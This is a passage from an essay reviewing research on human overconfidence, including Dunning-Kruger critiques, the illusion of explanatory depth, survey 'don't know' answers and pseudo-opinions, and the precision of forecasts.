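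Binnendyk and Pennycook tried to remove the effect of skill. They briefly flashed ten blurred pictures and asked what each showed, for instance a chimpanzee or a baseball player. People got about 6 out of 10 right, where blind guessing would give 5, and their estimates of their own scores had almost no relation to their actual scores. The researchers reasoned that anyone who claimed a high score must have got their confidence from something other than the task. In a series of studies with 1,293 participants, people who claimed high scores were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, to find randomly generated sentences profound, and to claim to know about things the researchers had made up.

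Li, Hale and Moore, in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, are more doubtful. They had 402 baseball fans predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. Ten months later, 161 of them did similar tasks again. Neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from one task to another. Overprecision may be stable, but the result depended on how they measured it. In further studies they measured precision in four ways, including a bet and a 90 per cent range, and the results agreed less than they should have if all four measured the same thing.

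The two teams may both be right. Some people seem generally readier than others to claim that they did well. On a task where nobody does well, this readiness is overconfidence, but it could be justified on a task where such a person has real skill. Overconfidence depended on the task in one of Binnendyk and Pennycook's own studies. Its 323 participants answered six trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second). On average, they thought they had got 4.4 right but had got 2.8. On six questions about numbers and probability, the same people estimated 3.3 on average and got 3.3.

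A person who finds they are overconfident about one subject has learned little about how confident they should be about another. To find out, they would have to write down their confidence in their answers on that subject too, and check how many were right.

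## Do people notice what they do not understand?

Hardly anyone records how sure they were of their answers and how often they were right. Without such a record, people suspend judgement only if they notice that they don't understand a question or lack the facts, and researchers have found many people who don't notice. Some do badly on a test and think they did well. Others believe they know how a zip works until they try to explain it, claim to have heard of things that don't exist, or are satisfied with half the relevant facts. Some of these findings have held up better than others.

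### The lowest quarter of scorers

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill often also lack the means to notice that they lack it. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar, for example, makes mistakes and cannot see them for the same reason. The paper opens with the case of McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks without a disguise in 1995 because he thought lemon juice on his face would hide him from the cameras.

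To test this, they gave students at Cornell University various tests and asked them to estimate their rank among their fellow students as a percentile, where 50 is exactly average and 99 is the top. In a study of humour, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and did well if their ratings resembled those of professional comedians. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Three other tests gave similar results:

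| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: real rank | Lowest quarter: own guess | Highest quarter: real rank | Highest quarter: own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

In the table, the worst scorers rated themselves below the best scorers every time, though by much less than their scores warranted. This does not support the common summary of the "Dunning-Kruger effect", that the less someone knows, the more confident they are.

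Several weeks after the grammar test, students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters came back and marked five other students' papers. The best students marked more accurately, with a correlation of 0.66 between their marks and the true scores, against 0.37 for the weakest. Seeing those papers led the best students to raise their estimates of their own rank, but the weakest did not lower theirs.

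The card puzzles were a more direct test. In one, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over A and 4, but many people turn over A and 7. The lowest quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of the students a short lesson on such puzzles and asked everyone to look at their own answers again. The lowest scorers who had the lesson lowered their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

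This is good evidence that people can fail to see their mistakes because they lack the skill being tested. But the puzzles have a tempting wrong answer, so someone who falls for it may get all ten wrong without doubting any of them. By contrast, the logical reasoning study used an ordinary test, on which the lowest quarter got an average of 9.6 questions out of 20 right and may have had some idea which answers were guesses.

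Kruger and Dunning argue that people overestimate themselves when they know enough to come up with an answer but not enough to check it. They accept that people sometimes recognise their limits. People have little trouble suspending judgement when no answer occurs to them. Most know, for example, that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. Bad golfers can also tell that they are bad from where the ball lands.

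### How much of the pattern is arithmetic?

In 2002 Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller objected that much the same results would appear even if low scorers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. This would happen if people generally rated themselves above average and their ratings were only loosely related to their real ranks.

Suppose that every student in the humour study starts from the idea that they are at the 66th percentile, which was the average rating the students gave themselves. Each of them has only a vague sense of how good they really are, so their rating moves away from 66 by just a quarter of the distance between their real rank and the middle. Each rating also contains some random error, of the same typical size for everyone. On average, then,

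rating = 66 + 0.25 × (real rank − 50).

The figure of a quarter comes from the study itself. The correlation between the students' ratings and their ranks was 0.39, and the published results imply that the ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 18 points, against 29 for the ranks. The slope of the line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, 0.39 × 18/29, or about 0.25. The formula gives these results:

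| Quarter | Average real rank | Average rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 57 | +44 |
| Second | 37.5 | 63 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 69 | +7 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 75 | −12 |

The real students in the lowest quarter rated themselves at 58. The formula comes within about a point of that, even though it assumes everyone is equally able to judge themselves.

Kruger and Dunning had foreseen part of this objection. They accepted that people with extremely low scores would on average give less extreme ratings because of regression to the mean, but argued that this alone would produce equal errors at the top and the bottom. In their studies, the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the highest quarter's. The same is true in the example. Regression alone would give errors of 28 points in each direction, but everyone also rates themselves 16 points too high, so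 the error is 44 points at the bottom and 12 at the top.

Using ranks also makes the bottom quarter look worse, because its members cannot rank above the 25th percentile. Fortune (2023) argues that this grossly exaggerates how much they overestimate themselves. Ranking does not account for all of the overestimation, since the lowest quarter in the logical reasoning study also thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly when they had answered 9.6. But someone with a very low score has little room to guess too low. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their account on such limits at the ends of the scale.

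Low scorers in the example still judge themselves badly, but so do all the others, because the students' ratings of themselves hardly depend on how good they are. Most students say "somewhat above average", which is furthest from the truth for those at the bottom. If this is right, the lesson of the original studies applies to everyone. People's sense of how they compare with others is a poor guide to where they stand, whether they are good or bad at the task.

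### Are low scorers especially blind?

If low scorers have less insight into their own ability, their self-ratings should scatter more widely than other people's, or the line relating ratings to skill should be flatter at the bottom than at the top. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) found neither pattern in 929 people who took an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence. The correlation between people's intelligence and how far their ratings fell from the line was only −0.05.

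Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thinks that the way Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the ratings may have hidden the effect. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with other people, and Gignac and Zajenkowski turned the boxes into IQ scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Someone who marked box 20 counted as claiming an IQ of 135, higher than 99 per cent of people. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant "better than about 80 per cent", which is an IQ of about 112. Someone who marked box 10 counted as claiming an IQ of 85 but probably meant about 96. If so, the conversion makes low scorers look less overconfident than they were and high scorers more overconfident. Hiller admits that he has not tested what participants meant. But he points out that the highest scorers underestimate themselves in most studies and overestimated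 themselves in this one, as one would expect if the conversion had inflated their ratings.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), avoided this problem by asking people to estimate their scores. They repeated two of the original tests on a much larger scale, with 3,515 people taking the grammar test and 3,543 the logical reasoning test. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. Both models, like Moore and Healy's account, combine what a person expected with their impression of whether each answer was right. One model assumes that everybody misjudges the same share of their answers, and the other that low scorers misjudge a larger share.

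The model in which low scorers have less insight fitted better on both tests. In that model, people with the lowest possible score misjudged 45 per cent of their answers on the grammar test and 50 per cent on the logical reasoning test, which is no better than tossing a coin. People with a perfect score misjudged 35 per cent on both. With thousands of participants, such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but allowing for it did little to improve the predictions. It reduced the total squared error by about 1 per cent on grammar and 1.6 per cent on logic. When Jansen and colleagues divided people into quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two models were hard to tell apart.

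*Skill and self-knowledge*, a 2022 study, found even less support for the original explanation. A low score is partly bad luck, so a low scorer who rates themselves as average may be right. The study therefore measured people's skill on one set of trials and their errors in judging themselves on another. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and error was −0.57 when people compared themselves with others and −0.43 when they estimated their own scores. But differences in how well people monitored their own performance contributed almost nothing to this pattern, or weakly counteracted it.

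Dunning, Kruger and their colleagues have defended their explanation. According to Jansen and colleagues, Ehrlinger et al. (2008) corrected for measurement error, added studies in more realistic settings, and still concluded that poor performers lack insight. The effect may also depend on the subject, since *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* did not clearly find it. On present evidence, low scorers do overestimate themselves. There is strong evidence that they are also especially unable to see their own mistakes on tasks such as the card puzzles, but on ordinary tests this inability explains at most a small part of the pattern.

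### How does a zip work?

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied whether people know how well they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way.

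People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to write explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Ratings fell more for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia finds out as soon as they try to name it, but someone who can picture a zip's slider and teeth may mistake that picture for an explanation.

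*Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods* reports Rozenblit and Keil's view that people rarely have to explain things and so seldom discover how little they can explain. Another possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the English question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

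This raises a doubt about whether the fall in ratings shows an illusion. A person might give a high rating because they took the question to be about using the zip, then a lower one once they realised it was about the mechanism, and both ratings would be accurate. Rozenblit and Keil's training makes this less likely, because participants had seen examples of what deep understanding meant before they gave any ratings. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found the illusion again for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They had expected people who feel powerful to be more prone to it, but power made only a small difference.

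### Explaining a policy

People who misjudge how well they understand a tax may vote for the wrong one, so Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) tried the method on political policies. According to *Too humble for words*, they expected people who discovered how little they understood a policy to become less extreme in their views about it. Participants rated how strongly they supported or opposed policies such as a national flat tax and how well they understood them. They then tried to explain step by step how the policies would work, and gave both ratings again. Their confidence in their understanding fell and their opinions became more moderate. People who only listed reasons for their opinions did not become more moderate.

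Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) reported three close replications, again with plans published in advance, in which explaining policies did not make people more moderate. The original result on moderation is therefore doubtful, so asking for explanations may not be a reliable way to get people to suspend judgement when they ought to. The illusion of explanatory depth for devices is not in doubt.

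There is also reason to expect the moderating effect to be weak, because people support many policies for the sake of their values, and finding out that they can't explain a policy doesn't change those values. Someone who wants the government to cap medicine prices so that sick people can afford them may discover that they have no idea how the cap would work, and still want it. This is only partly reasonable, since whether a cap would make medicines easier to get depends on how it works. It seems that people can notice that they don't understand something without treating this as a reason to be less sure.

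### Claiming to know what does not exist

Failing to explain how a zip works shows only that a person knows less than they thought. Psychologists can show more directly that people are mistaken about their knowledge by asking them about things the researchers made up. Claiming to know about such things is called *overclaiming*.

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 particular terms, three of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim some knowledge of the invented terms, even among people with the same actual financial knowledge.

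The link remained when the researchers warned participants that some of the terms were fictitious, which suggests that people were not claiming such knowledge just to look clever. In another study, an easy geography quiz made some participants feel more expert, and they were then more likely to say that they were familiar with towns that do not exist. Since the quiz had not taught them anything about those towns, the feeling of expertise seems to have been a cause of the false claims.

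People who overclaim may not be claiming much. "Pre-rated stocks" sounds like something from the financial pages, and a person who says they know a little about it may be reporting a real but mistaken sense of familiarity. This is still a failure to notice ignorance, but it is milder than inventing a definition. In later work, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that people who actually knew more about a subject overclaimed somewhat less. People therefore appear to overclaim more because they believe they are experts than because they lack knowledge. This fits Binnendyk and Pennycook's finding that people who claimed high scores on the picture test also overclaimed.

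### Deciding on half the facts

A person can also understand everything they have read without noticing that something is missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives the example of a driver who honks at a stationary car, then sees a mother with a pushchair crossing in front of it.

In one experiment, 1,261 people in the United States read an article about a fictitious school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral piece of information. Everyone else read the neutral information and the three arguments for only one side.

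People who had read only one side thought their information was just as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to make a recommendation. But 55 per cent of the control group favoured merging, compared with about 88 per cent of people who had read only the arguments for it and about 23 per cent of those who had read only the arguments against. People who had read one side were also slightly more confident that their recommendation was the best one, averaging 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 65 in the control group. Every group expected most other people to agree with them.

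Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find this obvious, because nobody told the participants that the article left anything out. But the article gave three reasons for merging two schools and none against it, which should have made participants wonder what the other side would say, since few real decisions are so easy. The one-sidedness seems to have made them more confident instead. When asked how curious they would be to read a second article, they gave an average of 70 out of 100, yet they did not see the possibility of learning more as a reason to doubt their first conclusion.

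The researchers also expected people to cling to their first recommendation after reading the missing arguments, but this prediction failed. About two thirds did, but enough changed their minds that 52 per cent now favoured merging, close to the control group's 55. Their confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people were willing to change their minds because nobody had strong feelings about an invented school. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had found that people with firm views on capital punishment kept them after reading mixed evidence. If Gehlbach's explanation is right, people who have only half the facts can be corrected fairly easily while the question is new to them, and less easily once they have taken a side.

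### Strong opinions about science

*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of attitudes to seven issues on which scientists largely agree, such as climate change, and to Covid-19 vaccines, masks and social distancing. The people most opposed to the scientific consensus scored lowest on tests of knowledge and rated their own knowledge highest. Going by their scores, they had good reason to suspend judgement or defer to somebody who knew more.

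In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) note that the result came from looking at people who reject the consensus. It leaves open how sure the consensus's strong supporters are, so it does not show that overconfidence is peculiar to opponents of science. It also held for most of the issues but not all. Fonseca and colleagues asked 2,051 adults in the United Kingdom whether the benefits of genetic science were exaggerated and whether the people in charge of it could be trusted. Respondents with strong opinions in either direction thought they understood the science better than people near the middle did, but only the strong supporters scored higher on twelve true-or-false questions.

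The relationship is modest, with attitudes accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in how well people thought they understood the science. Only 47 people were strongly negative on the question about trust, and only 29 on the question about exaggeration. Surveys like these also cannot show whether people's attitudes or their sense of understanding came first. Someone may reject vaccines because they overrate their understanding, or they may reject them for some other reason and come to feel well informed by reading a lot of material that agrees with them.

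Fonseca and colleagues also doubt that such people must be unable to recognise their own incompetence, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation would suggest. They imagine someone who believes that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. This person might worry that eating one would transfer its genes to them, just as eating a sprayed crop might expose them to pesticide. Their reasoning is sound, but it starts from a false belief. Because they already have an answer, they don't see a gap in their knowledge, as someone who had never heard anything about genes in tomatoes could.

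This may be why a little knowledge can be worse than none for knowing when to hold back. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), by Lackner and colleagues, used four large surveys spanning 30 years in Europe and the United States. It measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have said "I don't know", rather than by asking them to rate themselves, according to the summary *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024). People with a middling amount of knowledge were the most overconfident and had the most negative attitudes towards scientists, whereas Light and colleagues found the strongest opposition among the people who knew least. The findings may differ because one study asked about particular disputes and the other about scientists in general. Lackner and colleagues'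 measure is more relevant to suspending judgement because it records whether people declined to answer. The people who knew least were more willing to do so than those who knew a bit more.

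## When people say "I don't know", are they right?

People can misjudge what they know by giving an opinion with no basis for it, or by saying "I don't know" when their guess would have been a good one. Survey researchers have studied both errors because they have to decide whether to offer "don't know" as an answer and how to interpret it.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. There was no such act. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a news item about the survey, one third of respondents gave a firm opinion. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1980) used two real but very obscure pieces of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act and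 the Monetary Control Act, and also got opinions from about a third. (Pollsters had long repeated a story that 70 per cent of the public had a view on an invented "Metallic Metals Act", but Schuman and Presser concluded that it was apocryphal.)

In both teams' surveys, the share of people who gave an opinion fell from about a third to around one in ten when interviewers explicitly offered a "no opinion" option. In one of Bishop's experiments, it fell from 24 to 4 per cent when people could say that they hadn't thought much about the issue, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. So most people who give a pseudo-opinion will admit that they have none if they are offered that answer.

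Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, tried the experiment in Britain. In August 2006, interviewers asked people how far they supported or opposed one of two invented bills. Fifteen per cent took a side on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11 per cent on an "Agricultural Trade Bill". The interviewers did not offer "don't know", and between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle answer, "neither support nor oppose". Sturgis and Smith suspect that many used it to avoid saying they had never heard of the bill, in which case the results make people with no attitude to the bill look neutral.

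This probably happens with real subjects too. When Pew Research Center let Americans and Australians say they had never heard of certain foreign leaders or were not sure about them, most of the people who chose these answers would otherwise have given a moderate opinion.

### What were the respondents doing?

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) recounts that studies of American voters in the 1950s found a public very different from the rational citizens of democratic theory. Philip Converse, a political scientist who worked on such studies, argued in 1964 that many survey answers do not express any opinion. The same people had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some issues their answers changed in a way that real changes of mind could hardly explain.

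Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question three times, two years apart. If 400 have a firm opinion and the other 600 toss a coin each time, about 700 will give the same answer in any two interviews. If instead everyone has a real opinion and 30 per cent change sides between one interview and the next, 700 will give the same answer after two years but only 580 after four. Converse found that answers on some issues matched about as well over four years as over two, as in the coin-tossing case. He called such random answers "nonattitudes".

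In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), Pierce and Rose used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had real attitudes on policy. They argued that people with real attitudes can give answers that vary over time without being random. Somebody who mildly favours a policy may say yes on a day when its benefits come to mind and no on another. This is a fair objection to counting everyone whose answers change as having no opinion, but it doesn't apply to people who give an opinion on an invented law.

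Schuman and Presser concluded that people who give an opinion on an obscure act make "an educated (though wrong) guess" about what it is, and then answer sensibly about what they have imagined. In Sturgis and Smith's survey, Labour voters were more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith think these voters took it to be about aid to poor countries, which was in the news at the time. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not ask respondents what they thought the bill was.

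HuffPost and the polling company YouGov tested the effect of party loyalty in 2013 by reviving a question about the Public Affairs Act. The online survey offered "unsure" as an answer. Of respondents told only that "some people" wanted to repeal the act, 15 per cent gave an opinion. When told that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39 per cent of Republicans disagreed, against 3 per cent of Democrats. When told that Republicans in Congress wanted to, 28 per cent of Democrats disagreed, against 4 per cent of Republicans. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports a British version of the survey, which found 9 per cent in favour of repeal and 9 per cent against.

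Respondents had good reason to believe that the act existed, since the question implied it and pollsters rarely invent laws. It can also be reasonable to be wary of a proposal from a politician one distrusts. But distrust justifies only a slight leaning, and a survey records that leaning the same way as the opinion of someone who has read the law.

Sturgis and Smith found that knowing more about politics made people less likely to give an opinion on the invented bills, while saying they were interested in politics made them more likely to. On the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of interest multiplied the odds of giving an opinion by about 2.5. The link was stronger when the interviewer asked about interest first, presumably because people who have just claimed to follow politics are reluctant to admit they have no view. As with the invented financial terms, how well informed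 people think they are seems to matter more than what they know.

### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that surveys understate what people know about politics, because cautious people say "don't know" where bolder people with no more knowledge guess and are sometimes right. He recommended that surveys follow educational tests and stop offering "don't know" on factual questions. Pew Research Center similarly worries that someone who is fairly sure, but not certain, that unemployment is close to 10 per cent may choose "don't know" because it is literally true.

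One can test this by pressing people who say "don't know" for their best guess. Suppose 40 people say they don't know the answer to a question with four options. If they really know nothing, about 10 of them will be right by luck. If 22 are right, perhaps 16 knew the answer and a quarter of the other 24 guessed correctly, or perhaps a larger number knew enough to rule out some of the options.

In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), Sturgis, Smith and a colleague found that people who had said "don't know" did statistically no better than chance when asked to guess. A test like this could miss a small amount of hidden knowledge, but Robert Luskin and John Bullock (2011) reached the same conclusion in a randomised experiment on large American surveys. Drawing on several of these studies, *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* estimates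 that only about 3 per cent of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" when the answer is among the options. *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015) found that people who say "don't know" tend to know less than people who answer wrongly. This makes sense, since many people who pick a wrong answer have at least heard something about the subject.

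Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. Two gave the same result, but on the third, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, "don't know" answers did hide knowledge. Brown and Pope think this is because employers on the site check for careless work, so workers learn to avoid mistakes. If so, whether "don't know" hides knowledge depends on how much people mind being wrong.

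Matthew Graham's *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) supports this reading. Graham analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" to a question accounted for about half the variation in how confident the other respondents were in their answers. On a set of questions about whether people viewed certain politicians favourably, it accounted for more than 90 per cent.

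Graham explains this with a threshold model, in which people say "don't know" when their confidence falls below some level, such as 50 per cent. If people's confidence on one question is spread evenly from 40 to 100 per cent, a sixth of them say "don't know" and the rest are 75 per cent confident on average. If it is spread evenly from 10 to 70 per cent on a harder question, two thirds say "don't know" and the rest average only 60 per cent. People just below the threshold still know something. If there are four options, someone who is 45 per cent sure of one of them should easily beat chance.

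On Graham's account, "don't know" can conceal some knowledge, whereas Luskin and Bullock found hardly any. Both can be right if most people in ordinary surveys answer when they have the slightest inkling, so that those who say "don't know" know almost nothing, while Mechanical Turk workers wait until they are surer. The surveys on invented laws also suggest a low threshold for answering, since people took sides on laws they could not have heard of. *Self-Awareness of Political Knowledge*, another of Graham's papers, reports that on 24 factual questions about politics, people who were more certain were more often right, even about facts that embarrassed their own party.

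Researchers who study health risks have found the same thing outside politics. *Dismissing "don't know" responses to perceived risk survey items* describes a decade of research on people who say they don't know their own risk of a disease. Such answers are common in the United States, even for well-publicised hazards, and especially among marginalised groups. People who give them do less to protect their health. The researchers conclude that these people probably do lack the knowledge, and that discarding their answers means overlooking the people who most need information.

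### Knowing at once that one does not know

Most people asked for the middle name of the Norwegian minister of fisheries would say "no idea" without searching their memory for long. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey studied this in 1981 by having students memorise sentences about people, such as "John has a pencil". Some sentences stated that a fact was unknown. The students were slower to answer "don't know" about those facts than about things the sentences had never mentioned.

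This seems backwards, since the students had learned that the first kind of fact was unknown. Glucksberg and McCloskey suggest this happens because people first search quickly for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they check whether it answers the question, which takes time even when it doesn't.

If this is right, a quick "no idea" is fairly trustworthy, because it means that nothing relevant came to mind. The Public Affairs Act may mislead people because the words "public affairs" do bring something to mind, so respondents go on to the slower stage and try to make an answer from it. *Measuring misperceptions*, also by Graham, describes a long tradition of attitude research which holds that most survey answers come about this way, as inferences people make on the spot from whatever they can recall.

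### Asking the same person twice

If a person's first answer used everything they knew, a second guess would add nothing. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either alone. When the second guess came straight after the first, the gain was about a tenth of the gain from averaging with a stranger's guess. When it came three weeks later, the gain rose to about a third.

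Averaging helps when one guess is too high and the other too low. If an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1780 and then 1830, they are off by 20 and 30 years, but the average, 1805, is off by only 5. If both guesses are too early, say 1760 and 1780, they are off by 40 and 20 years, and the average is off by 30, halfway between. So averaging never does worse than picking one of the two guesses at random would do on average, though it can do worse than the better guess.

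Boing Boing (2009) describes an experiment with a better way of producing the second guess. People first guessed the dates of historical events. Some then guessed again, which helped little. Others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, work out what those reasons implied and then guess again. Averaging their two guesses improved accuracy about half as much as averaging with another person's guess would have.

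People therefore often know a little more about a quantity than their first answer reflects. But the gains from a second guess are modest, and there are none for someone whose first guess had no basis.

### How finely can people guess?

Before President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, his military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but their written advice said it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that it would probably work.

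Intelligence agencies still prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Many analysts think world politics is too complicated for a difference between 60 and 70 per cent to mean anything. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (not the philosopher Jane Friedman), Joshua Baker and colleagues, tested this view on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date.

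They scored each forecast with the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance scores 0.4² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a broader category and scored it again, using seven, three or two categories. The seven match the phrases that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The three correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high confidence". The two say only whether something is likely, so every forecast becomes 25 or 75 per cent.

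| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Loss with seven categories | Loss with three | Loss with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2 per cent) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The large losses for superforecasters are partly due to arithmetic. If one of them gives 95 per cent to something that then happens, the score is 0.0025. Rounding to 75 per cent makes it 0.0625, which is 25 times as bad, but both are small errors. Much of the loss arises because these forecasters can no longer say that they are nearly certain. Rounding to seven equal categories made their forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent 86 per cent worse on average, and those around 50 per cent only 1.8 per cent worse. In *Precision of sets of forecasts*,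 a discussion on LessWrong, one participant rejects rounding altogether as a way to measure precision, and another replies that it depends on the scoring rule.

Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy by using seven phrases to express probability. Rounding their most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories typically improved them slightly, as one would expect if people are too sure of their answers. So there is strong evidence against saying only "likely" or "unlikely", but much weaker evidence against using seven well-defined phrases.

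Having no opinion also leads to worse scores. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would score 0.25 each time. Even untrained volunteers working alone did better, averaging 0.189, although most of them must have felt they knew little about, say, Chinese growth in the next quarter. A score of 0.25 is easy to beat, because governments usually survive and wars usually don't start. Expecting no change would often be enough, but a person who does that is still using what they know.

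The ability to make fine distinctions was also fairly widespread. Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 categories of probability. Among forecasters in general, education, skill with numbers and style of thinking did not predict who could make finer distinctions. People with an hour's training in probability and people who worked in a team did better.

### How far ahead?

Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but they point out that the data cannot show whether precision is useful in forecasts several years ahead.

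Other evidence suggests that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead people predict. Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournament, had earlier spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the subject. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

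None of this evidence comes close to covering the thousands of years that Dickens and DiGiovanni argued about, so anyone who acts on a best guess about the far future has to assume that forecasts keep some accuracy that far ahead.

### Should people say "I don't know" more often?

"I don't know" is a good answer to questions about particular things that one may never have heard of, such as a law. People answer these too readily, and when they do say "don't know" they are nearly always right. The answer is less suitable for questions of quantity or probability, because someone asked how long the Nile is, or whether a government will fall by June, usually has some information, as Yudkowsky did about the apples, and could give a wide range or a rough probability instead.

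People often avoid such wide ranges because they seem unhelpful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little could give either a vague answer they were confident in or a precise one they doubted, and they often chose the precise one to be informative. This may be one source of overprecision. Ackerman and Goldsmith also suggest that "don't know" is important in such cases because it lets people avoid an answer that is either useless or probably wrong.

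People rarely say "I don't know" unprompted. In two experiments by Alan Scoboria and Stephanie Fisico, summarised by business.mega.mu (2013), students watched a video and then answered questions about it, some of which had no answer. Students whom the researchers encouraged to say "I don't know" did best, while those who received no advice did no better than those who could not give that answer. Answers improved further when the interviewer asked students what they meant by "I don't know", since they could mean that the video didn't show something or that they had forgotten it.

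Pollsters seldom give such encouragement. Luskin and colleagues found that fewer than 9 per cent of 180 media polls explicitly offered "don't know" or "not sure". According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, leaving the option out on unfamiliar subjects can make answers more random, especially among the least informed, and so misrepresent support for a policy. In another experiment, researchers paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and also paid them something for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was about 80 per cent smaller than among people who weren't paid.

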